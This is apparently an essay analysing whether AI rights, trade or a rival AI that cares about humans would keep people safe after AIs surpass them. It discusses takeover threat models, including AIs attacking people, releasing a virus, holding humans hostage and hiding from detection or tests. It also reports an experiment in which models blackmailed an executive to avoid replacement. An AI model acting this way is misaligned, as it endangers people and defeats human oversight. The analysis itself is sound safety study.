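Both sides gain from a contract. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could enforce a deal of that size. Salib and Goldstein suppose that each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could have won by a surprise attack. An AI that expects humans to keep trading therefore does better by trading than by attacking.

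Attacking is still the best response to a side that is about to attack, so peace also requires each side to trust the other. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights while AIs are still weak. People could take everything these AIs produced, so paying them would be a believable sign that people meant to keep trading.

The calculation leaves out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less than immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally mean only that more trades were needed, but discounting could make trade the worse choice however long trade lasted. An AI that discounted the future by 5 percent a year would value an endless series of yearly gains at about 20 times one year's gain. It would therefore prefer an attack that gained it 5,000 immediately unless trade with humans gained it more than about 250 a year.

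The 5,000 is also a fixed sum, whereas an AI that had seized everything could keep inventing and building. The AI would therefore be comparing how much it would grow with people to how much it would grow without them. Trade protects people only if their contribution to that growth would be worth more than what they own and use.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* cites evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today, and in an experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. This is good evidence about groups that can remain useful to each other. But trade does not always prevent war even between such groups. Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

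### When rights would not be enough

Salib and Goldstein make their case only for AIs of moderate power, which might defeat humanity but could not be sure of doing so without heavy losses. If the first candidates for rights are far stronger than that, they write, "We are dead either way." A moderately powerful AI might use its earnings to become that strong, so Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs any right to copy themselves freely, improve themselves without oversight or keep their activities private. Fines could deter an AI from breaking these rules only if it owned property.

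One proposed deterrent is a system that would cripple the production of advanced computer chips if AIs attacked. This would hurt AIs more than people, who can live without such chips. The threat would work until the AIs had stockpiled enough chips or had a chip factory that people could not reach.

*Consider granting AIs freedom* (Matthew Barnett, 2024) supports the proposal with the example of an AI that wants only to produce as many paperclips as possible. If it is about as capable as a human, theft or violence might get it imprisoned or switched off, which would mean fewer paperclips. If the law lets it earn money, it can buy them instead. Barnett accepts that such rights would not restrain an AI that wanted to steal for its own sake, and he would combine them with controls on AIs.

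Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that whatever the law allowed, an AI would look for ways to gain by breaking it. An AI that wants paperclips gets more of them if it can own property, and more still if it can also start a pandemic. If it is bound by a contract that humans are managing badly, and expects to double its wealth if those humans fall ill and die, it might release a virus even with a 40 percent chance of being caught. Byrnes thinks people rarely search for such plans because they badly want to fit in with those around them, and he sees no reason to expect AIs to have that desire.

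Property would give an AI more to lose if it were caught. But AIs do not get sick, so a pandemic that ruined its human customers might leave its business intact. Deterring it would require heavy fines and reliable detection, and detection becomes harder as AIs get better at hiding what they do.

### Giving AIs a stake

Salib and Goldstein accept that the rights they propose for AIs would stop protecting people once human work was worth nothing to AIs. Assadi's version of the argument still applies at that point. He thinks AIs would avoid robbing even people who lived entirely off their investments, because doing so would alarm other owners.

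Assadi also explains how AIs might come to depend on human property law. Their abilities are uneven. When he wrote, the best models could solve olympiad mathematics problems but struggled to book a flight. He expects this unevenness to cause a long period in which AIs and people need each other and AIs acquire savings under the existing rules. By the time they no longer need people, AIs would have their own property to protect.

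He adds a commercial argument that Salib and Goldstein do not make, since they take the AIs' goals as given. If AIs could keep their wages, a company would recover the cost of training one only if the AI wanted to pay it back. Companies would then have a stronger reason to learn how to give AIs the intended goals. But an AI that wants to repay its maker might not care about anyone else. Companies might also find it easier to lobby against AI wages than to solve a hard technical problem.

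Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, expects AIs to outcompete humans completely in the economy. After that, shares and government payments will be worth something only if AIs still respect the law. He thinks people start in a strong bargaining position because they own the factories, the power supply and the money. An AI that leased a car factory from people would grow faster than a rival that tried to build its own civilization in the desert.

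Patel compares AIs to Americans with six-figure incomes, who give up roughly a fifth of their pay to support old people they have never met. They pay because it is easier than becoming outlaws or emigrating, but they might leave if the tax rate were 99 percent or the law forbade them to work. Patel wants people to avoid imposing similar conditions on AIs.

But American pensioners can vote, and the government that pays them still depends on human workers and soldiers. One critic of Patel's essay thought that few groups, if any, had kept their political power after losing all their economic power, and mentioned the European aristocracy as a group that had lost both.

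### Whether people would have anything to sell

People who doubt that AIs would trade with humans often point out that humans do not trade with ants. Grace (2023) thinks the reason is not that ants have nothing to offer. They could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, finding leaks or carrying glue into small cracks. She estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about 2 kilograms of food a day, so $5 worth of sugar might be enough to hire it. She guesses that the colony could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean for that price, while human cleaners charge about $35 an hour.

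Grace concludes that people do not trade with ants because they cannot communicate with them. Nobody can tell a colony what work to do or offer it honey in exchange for leaving the kitchen. AIs and people can talk, so this obstacle does not apply to trade between them.

Language makes bargains possible, but the stronger side may still prefer not to bargain. Slave owners could talk to the people they enslaved, and the Cherokee negotiated in English with the government that removed them. Useful exchange is also possible without language when an animal's habits happen to suit people, as with bees. Grace herself notes that farmers have used ants to control pests since about the year 400.

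She also admits that ants can do things humans cannot, whereas people may eventually be unable to do anything AIs cannot. She argues that it could still be worth paying people to move out of the way. But an AI would pay no more than it would cost to remove them by force, and people who had already moved would have nothing left to sell.

The usual reply is that people could find work even if AIs were better at everything, because of *comparative advantage*. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less by doing it than another worker would. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own taxes in half an hour, but would lose $500 in fees. Betty, an accountant, needs an hour but charges only $300, so Alice hires her.

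The same reasoning applies to an AI with a limited number of chips. In an invented example, an AI using one chip is a thousand times as good as a person at research and ten times as good at inspecting machines.

| | AI using one chip for an hour | Person working for an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Value of research, if it does only that | $1,000 | $1 |
| Inspections, if it does only those | 20 | 2 |
| Research given up for each inspection | $50 | $0.50 |

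The AI should pay a person up to $50 for each inspection. That would be $100 an hour, which is good pay, even though the person is much worse at the job than the AI.

Now suppose factories produce so many chips that AIs have already done all the research worth more than $10 an hour per chip. An inspection then costs an AI only 50 cents in lost research, and a person can earn at most $1 an hour. The person works just as well as before and still has the comparative advantage. But if food and shelter cost more than $1 for each hour worked, the person cannot live on the wage.

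Salib and Goldstein recognize that comparative advantage does not guarantee anyone a living. It helps people most when AIs are short of something people do not need, such as advanced chips. If AIs are short of energy, feeding a worker uses energy they want, and they would do better to take it and let people starve. A powerful AI might end that shortage by inventing cheap fusion power, which would make chips the limit again. But AIs can also build more chip factories, so the limit might eventually be land or energy.

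The decline of working horses shows that a worker's wage can drop below the cost of keeping the worker alive. Britain still had about 3.25 million working horses in 1901, long after the steam engine arrived, partly because they were needed to carry goods to and from railway stations. Motor vehicles replaced them, and by 1924 there were fewer than two million. The economic historian Gregory Clark points out in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that there was always some wage at which the horses could have kept their jobs, but it would not have paid for their feed. In the United States, horses and mules ate the produce of about a quarter of the harvested cropland in 1915. As tractors replaced them, farmers could use that land to grow food for people.

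Horses also owned nothing, so they had no other income when their work lost its value. People could live on rent, dividends or public money, which would matter more to most of them than wages.

People might also go on working for each other. Salib and Goldstein note that if AIs were too expensive to hire for ordinary jobs, people would employ other people. A barber and a baker could both make a living as long as they could afford premises and flour. But if AIs had bid up the price of land and energy, the two could not make premises and flour affordable by trading with each other.

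### What a lawful retirement would buy

Barnett thinks people will become economically obsolete without being killed or robbed. He expects AIs and people who have upgraded their minds to acquire most of the world's wealth and power. Everyone else would have time to prepare and could retire comfortably on dividends, welfare, charity or help from relatives. A few might still work in jobs such as childcare, where customers may prefer a human. Others might become uploads of the kind Hanson imagined.

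A critic asked Barnett what would happen if AIs legally bought up farmland for other uses until large numbers of people could not feed themselves. Barnett agreed that this would be bad but thought it unlikely, because AIs would create so much wealth that providing for everyone would be easy. The critic was not convinced that a richer economy would produce more of what people needed, or that people would still have enough bargaining power to demand it.

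Landowners have displaced people lawfully before. In the Scottish Highlands, many landowners found that sheep farmers would pay more rent than the tenants who grew food there. Between 1807 and 1821, the Sutherland estate evicted thousands of people and moved many of them to small plots on the coast. Most survived, but they could move to the coast or emigrate. If AIs were buying land everywhere, people might have nowhere cheaper to go.

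AIs could outbid farmers for cropland if chips powered by solar panels there did work worth more than the crop, after the cost of the panels and chips. The world has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person. Solar panels covering that area would produce about 20 kilowatts on average, enough to run and cool roughly ten of today's leading AI chips. American solar developers already often offer several times the rent a farmer would pay.

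AIs would probably not need farmland at first. Cropland covers only about an eighth of the world's ice-free land, and deserts are sunnier. An AI economy might also expand into space before it filled the deserts. The danger would come if AIs kept growing on Earth faster than they could find other places to build.

Barnett may be right about total wealth but wrong about food, because an economy can make more machines but not more land. Suppose all wealth earns 30 percent a year. AIs reinvest everything they earn, while people spend 5 percent of their wealth each year. Human wealth then grows by 25 percent a year, and after 18 years people are about 55 times as rich. They can easily afford anything that factories make cheaply, but their share of all wealth has fallen by about half. If the price of land has risen as fast as total wealth, people can afford only about half as much land as at the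 start.

People who already owned land would be safer than those who had to rent or buy it. But the poorest half of the world's adults own only about 2 percent of its wealth, and most of them depend on their work for a living. If wages collapsed, even very high returns on capital would not help people who had none. Governments could buy shares in AI companies for their citizens while the shares were still affordable, as Norway invests its oil money for the whole country.

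Taxes could support people who owned nothing, if governments could still collect them. Patel worries that heavy taxes or strict rules would drive AI companies to countries without them. Land is easier to tax because an owner cannot move it abroad. But a land value tax would also fall on people who farmed their own land, and might force them to sell unless the law exempted them.

Governments can also reserve farmland for farming. Switzerland requires its cantons to preserve a total of about 440,000 hectares of their best cropland, in case the country has to feed itself. A worldwide rule of this kind would answer the farmland objection. But it would become more expensive every year for the AIs that wanted the land, so it would last only if people kept enough political power to defend it.

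### What rivalry changes

Salib and Goldstein's game does not require rival AIs. They treat all AIs as a single player and think the first highly capable AI may really act as one, since copies of it with identical goals could work together. Grace's point about language and the basic case for comparative advantage would also apply to a single AI.

In the first version of the inspection example, a single AI that employed everyone could offer little more than the $1 an hour that people could earn on their own. Two AIs that needed inspectors might bid the wage up towards $100, but only if inspectors were scarce, which they might not be with eight billion people looking for work. In the version with plentiful chips, even fierce competition could not raise the wage above $1 an hour. Rivalry also gives each AI other AIs to trade with, so it would lose less if its trade with humans ended.

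Assadi's argument requires many AIs, as Hanson's does. Patel's also relies partly on competition, since he expects AIs that break away from human law to fall behind those that work within it. Barnett's paperclip AI obeys the law because others could imprison it or switch it off. At first people might be strong enough to do this themselves, even if there were only one AI, but later it would take other AIs.

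It is hard to say how many rivals there would be. Barnett doubts that AIs will divide into individuals as neatly as people do, because AIs can share information easily and most will lack bodies. He compares them to ants, which one can count individually or by colony.

The farmland objection applies whether there is one AI or many, but rivalry could make the problem worse. A single AI could leave farmland alone without falling behind a competitor. If several AIs were competing, one that refused to build on farmland might fall behind those that did, so even AIs that would prefer to leave people the land that grows their food might keep buying it.

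## If one of the rivals cares about humans

Yudkowsky and Soares allow one exception to their argument. In *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, they write that AIs able to coordinate will leave nothing for humans "unless one of them already cares about us". Such an AI would make premise 3 false, and it might protect people even if every other AI was indifferent to them. Similarly, whales gained protectors who cared about them in the 1970s, after competing fleets had killed most of the whales.

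### The whaling moratorium

In 1972 a United Nations conference in Stockholm called for a ten-year halt to commercial whaling, and the United States backed it. The proposal needed three-quarters of the votes in the International Whaling Commission, and it failed there that year and in the next two. According to Greenpeace's *International Whaling Commission*, this changed because countries that had never hunted whales began joining the commission in 1979 out of concern for the whales. In July 1982 the commission voted 25 to 7 for a ban, with 5 abstentions, according to a hearing in the U.S. Congress that year.

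The vote did not bind the main whaling countries. The commission cannot enforce its rules (Mongabay, *Global moratorium on whaling a defining moment turns 40*, 2026), and a member that formally objects to a rule is exempt from it. Japan, Norway and the Soviet Union objected. But Japan fished in American waters, and under US law any country that undermined the commission could lose half its fishing rights there. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that Japan had promised to end commercial whaling because of this threat. Japan's fisheries minister said the government had looked for an alternative and found none.

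The threat worked only while Japan had fishing rights to lose. In 1988 the US commerce secretary ruled that Japan's "research" whaling undermined the commission, but by then American boats were catching the fish and Japan had no quota left. The legal scholar Kazuo Sumi called the penalty "purely symbolic". The president could still have banned imports of Japanese fish but chose not to. The United States also did not impose sanctions on Norway, which resumed commercial whaling in 1993.

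Most of the fall in whaling came before the ban took effect in 1986. Whalers killed about 700,000 whales in the 1960s, or 70,000 a year, according to the campaign group EIA. The annual catch had dropped by about nine-tenths by the time of the ban, as whales became scarce and demand fell. Whalers killed 6,718 whales in 1986 and 1,213 in 2023, according to Statista's *Whaling no end in sight*.

Some whale stocks have recovered well. Today in Conservation's *Commercial Whaling Banned (1982)* (2020) reports that humpbacks in the western South Atlantic increased from 1,000 to nearly 25,000 during the moratorium. But the commission had already banned humpback hunting in 1966, so the later ban can't explain the whole increase. It probably helped minke whales more, since fleets were still hunting them legally in the 1980s.

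Not all of the ban's supporters acted for the whales' sake. NOAA Fisheries' *International Whaling Commission*, an official American account, gives overhunting as the reason for the ban, which could equally be a reason to save whales for later hunting. Countries without whalers gave up nothing by voting for the ban, and the United States kept an exemption for native Alaskan hunters. Whales benefited from concern that mostly required little sacrifice. An AI that cared about humans might protect them in a similar way, by refusing to trade with AIs that harmed them. It would need to have something the other AIs wanted and to act much earlier than the whales' protectors did.

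### Five chances or one

More rivals could make it more likely that at least one cares about humans. Suppose each AI has a 10 percent chance of caring. If there are five AIs and their chances are independent, the chance that none cares is 0.9^5, or about 59 percent, which leaves about a 41 percent chance that at least one does. But if a single flaw in their shared training methods determines whether all five care, then either all of them care or none does, and the chance stays at 10 percent.

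The middle column below assumes even odds that a shared cause decides the matter for every AI.

| Number of AIs | Independent | Even odds of a shared cause | Always a shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 25% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 49% | 10% |

Different developers' models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Models guessing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

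A 2025 experiment by Anthropic, *Agentic Misalignment*, is more relevant, because a mistake in an exam is not a defect in an AI's goals. The researchers gave 16 models from several developers control of a fictional company's email. In one test, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in 12 percent. The researchers had designed the situation to leave few other options, and all these models are now old. Still, the results suggest that models from different companies share some bad behaviour but not all of it, which makes the middle column more believable than the other two.

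Independence helps only if one caring AI is enough to protect humans. In every column, an average of 0.5 of the five AIs care about humans. If humans needed three of the five on their side, the probability of getting three would be less than 1 percent if the AIs were independent, but 10 percent if a shared cause determined whether they cared.

Having more AIs also raises the chance that at least one wants to hurt people. If each of five AIs had an independent 2 percent chance of wanting this, the chance that at least one did would be nearly 10 percent. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a forum post, adds that even if no AI hates people, having many rogue AIs makes it more likely that one would gain from causing mass deaths, for example by starting a pandemic.

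### The price of Earth

If one AI cared about humans, it might be able to trade the others some of its resources for humanity's safety. Suppose five AIs divide the Sun's output equally. Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of that output. If the AI that cared gave up Earth's sunlight out of its own fifth, it would lose about 2.3 billionths of its share, and the other four would lose nothing.

This is compatible with Yudkowsky's 2024 comparison of Earth's sunlight to $77.18 of Bernard Arnault's fortune. He says that Arnault could easily spend $77 on a cookie, and that whether he would depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. In the example with five AIs, the one that cares about humans would be like Arnault wanting something that cost $386. Yudkowsky adds that if an AI wanted people to live, even a small solar system would be enough. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight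 billion people need around 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

He also explains why it is not enough for some AIs to want very little. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would consider it a failure and build another. Companies want AIs that work tenaciously on hard problems, and he expects at least one such AI to want all the sunlight it can get. The AI that cares about humans would therefore have to make a deal with its more ambitious rivals.

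If the caring AI would give up a millionth of its share to save Earth, the ambitious AIs could demand up to about 440 times what the sunlight was worth to them. People would survive as long as the AIs agreed on terms.

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* makes a similar estimate for an economy expanding into space. Keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach. A commenter replied that a billionth of the reachable galaxies may still be an entire galaxy. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of their fruit budget on apples. An AI that slightly liked humans might likewise always prefer another galaxy to keeping them alive.

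The post's author answered that this describes a slight preference, and that he meant an AI that would give up a small amount of its resources to keep people alive. He thinks even fairly utilitarian people would not kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. But that reluctance may come from a rule against killing, which an AI could lack. Sparing Earth would take few of an AI's resources, but this helps only if the AI values people's survival at a small fraction of everything it has, however much that becomes.

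### Christiano and Soares on slight kindness

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, debated this with Soares in 2023 in the comments on one of Soares's essays. Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 percent, but he objected to the claim that AIs would care so little about humans that they would kill everyone for raw materials. He defined kindness as the share of its resources an agent would spend helping whatever weak agents exist get what they want, and he thought humans would spend far more than a millionth. He argued that humans kill cows because they gain from it, and would not do so for an arbitrarily small gain.

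Christiano argued that humans are the only example so far of a highly intelligent species, and they turned out at least slightly kind. One would need to know what made humans so unusual to be confident that AIs would be a million times less kind. Developers also train AIs to imitate people and reward the AIs for acting kindly, which seems at least as likely to produce kindness as evolution was.

Spending on nature gives some support to his figure. A 2020 report by the Paulson Institute and its partners estimated that the world spent $124 billion to $143 billion a year on conserving biodiversity, more than a thousandth of global output. But much of that money protects things people use, such as clean water and fisheries, so the total overstates what people would spend on animals for the animals' own sake.

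Soares granted that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on fulfilling people's preferences in precisely the right way, there was a decent chance that living humans would enjoy their future. He doubted that the AI would do it that way. For instance, it might grant everyone's wishes, and only the most careful people would survive theirs. He also doubted that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He said he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if the same money could turn the fish into creatures that understood friendship. He guessed that if humans met a young alien species, they would teach it about friendship before giving it what it wanted.

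Christiano replied that ordinary people who want to help someone notice when that person hates the plan, and try something else. He thought it was misleading to call this a rare and precise form of caring. Soares was more worried about help that people would welcome. They might approve of every step and still end up with an outcome they would have rejected at the start, as a teenager might if given the power to commit permanently to a foolish philosophy.

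The debate led Soares to think it somewhat more likely that a misaligned AI would keep people and change them to suit itself instead of killing them. As Soares understood it, Christiano's position was that one could start with about a 50 percent chance of ordinary kindness and perhaps argue it down to 10 percent, but not to 0.1 percent. Soares thought Christiano's argument might support a chance of at least 0.1 percent. A later forum post, *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly* "nice", described the matter as still feeling "unresolved".

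Christiano's argument about survival is more convincing than Soares's. An AI that wanted to help people would have to misunderstand them badly to kill them all, since not wanting to die is one of the easiest human preferences to recognize. Soares's doubts are stronger when they concern whether people would keep control of their lives.

### Caring about a different humanity

Yudkowsky and Soares develop those doubts in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of their book's supplement. They note that even people who love nature might, if they could, remove mosquitoes that kill children and parasites that cause agony. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might change them too. It might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or decide that all animals count about equally and build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that outnumber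 every other animal. They offer these as illustrations and expect any real case to be stranger.

Dogs are a real example of how affection can lead to harm. People who love bulldogs have bred them for flat faces and large heads. As a result, many bulldogs struggle to breathe, and vets deliver most of their puppies by caesarean. The owners mean no harm, and the breed is not at risk of dying out.

Affection can also preserve a species in much smaller numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares note in *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?* that some horses survived the arrival of cars because their owners loved them. The number of horses in the United States has more than doubled since its low point around 1960, largely because people enjoy riding, but it is still about a quarter of what it was in 1915. Owners decide how many horses there are and which ones breed.

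An AI could spare humans without loving them. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that a superintelligence might aim to avoid coercing others. People could then keep some autonomy because they already existed, even if the AI would never have chosen to create them. This would be safer than affection in one respect, since an AI that did not want to interfere would not want to improve people. But it might also do nothing if another AI attacked them.

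Rivalry might limit the harm from distorted caring. If one AI wanted to make people more obedient and another wanted to make them more adventurous, an obvious compromise could be to leave people as they are. But the two AIs could also divide the population and each remake its half.

### When sparing Earth is expensive

Earth is a negligible share of what AIs might eventually own, but nearly everything they can reach at first. Their first mines, factories and power stations would all be here, and protecting the air and oceans from them would slow their growth. A single AI could accept a month's delay and lose almost nothing, because it could still use the resources of other stars afterwards.

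A month's delay could set back a competing AI much more. Suppose two AIs are equally strong and each doubles its industry every month. If the one that cares about humans pauses for a month to avoid poisoning the air and its rival does not, its industry will be half the size of its rival's, and it might then be too weak to protect anyone. If both paused, neither would fall behind, so how far the caring AI falls behind depends on whether they can agree to pause and check that the other is keeping its word. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* likewise lists an industrial race between AIs that cannot coordinate among the cases in which caring slightly about humans would not be enough.

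An AI with the resources to save people might still choose a method that uses very few of those resources. The same post suggests that an AI with very little motivation might let the oceans boil and keep humans in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software. It estimates that running people as software might take a trillionth of the AI's resources or less, compared with perhaps a billionth for preserving Earth. People who survived in a shelter would depend on the AI for everything.

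The notes guess that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of all people would die and there would be a 25 percent chance of extinction. They call themselves low-effort and the subject very speculative. The estimate includes deaths during the takeover, which a small amount of kindness from the AIs would do little to prevent.

### Humans as hostages

If one AI cares about humans, the others have a new reason to threaten humans, just as officials' concern for gorillas gave Congolese rebels a reason to take the gorillas hostage. Suppose the caring AI owns 20 percent of the world and would give up a tenth of its wealth to save humanity. A rival with a deadly enough virus could demand nearly 2 percent of the world in return for not releasing it. If the caring AI gave in once to each of the four other AIs, it would be left with about 13 percent. It would have fewer resources to resist the next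 demand, and people would be no safer.

The AI could try to make threats pointless by binding itself never to give in. If its rivals could verify this by reading its code, they would gain nothing by threatening people. If they could not, one might kill some people to test its resolve. Kidnapping gives mixed evidence about such a policy. A 2017 study by the think tank New America found that American hostages of jihadist groups were much less likely to be freed than hostages from continental Europe, where governments often paid ransoms. It found no clear sign that refusing to pay had reduced kidnappings of Americans.

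Other rivals might help for selfish reasons. An AI that extorted 2 percent of the world would become more dangerous to all of them, so they might punish extortion even if they did not care about the hostages. They would have less reason to intervene if they expected to extort others themselves.

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* considers it unlikely that an AI would threaten humans to extort a rival that cares about them, but expects the results to be worse than death if it did. An AI that wanted the largest possible concessions would threaten whatever its rival most wanted to prevent. The people threatened would have been better off, in this one respect, if no AI had cared about them.

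### Tipping a close contest

People might be able to help an AI that cares about them defeat its rival. For a time, they might be too weak to defeat or control any leading AI but still strong enough to decide a contest between two. They could give the friendly AI electricity, chips, legal permission and access to military bases, and refuse these to its rival.

How much human help would achieve depends on the kind of contest. Suppose each of two AIs has 49 units of strength and humans have 2. If the stronger side always wins, humans decide the outcome by joining one of them, though they could not if the AIs had 60 and 38 units. But if each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total strength, human help raises the friendly AI's chance only from 50 to 51 percent. Wars are usually somewhere in between, because luck matters but a small advantage can also grow.

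People would also have to know which AI to help. Both would claim to care about humans, and the one that was lying might be more persuasive. If people could only guess, they would help the wrong AI half the time. They would judge best if they had tested both AIs thoroughly while humans still controlled them, and could compare what each did when it believed nobody was watching. But an AI clever enough to compete for control of the world might have recognized the tests.

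Taking sides would also make people a target. An indifferent AI might ignore neutral humans, but it would have a military reason to attack human power stations that supplied its enemy. And a friendly AI that won outright would have no rival left to restrain it if its idea of what was good for people began to change.
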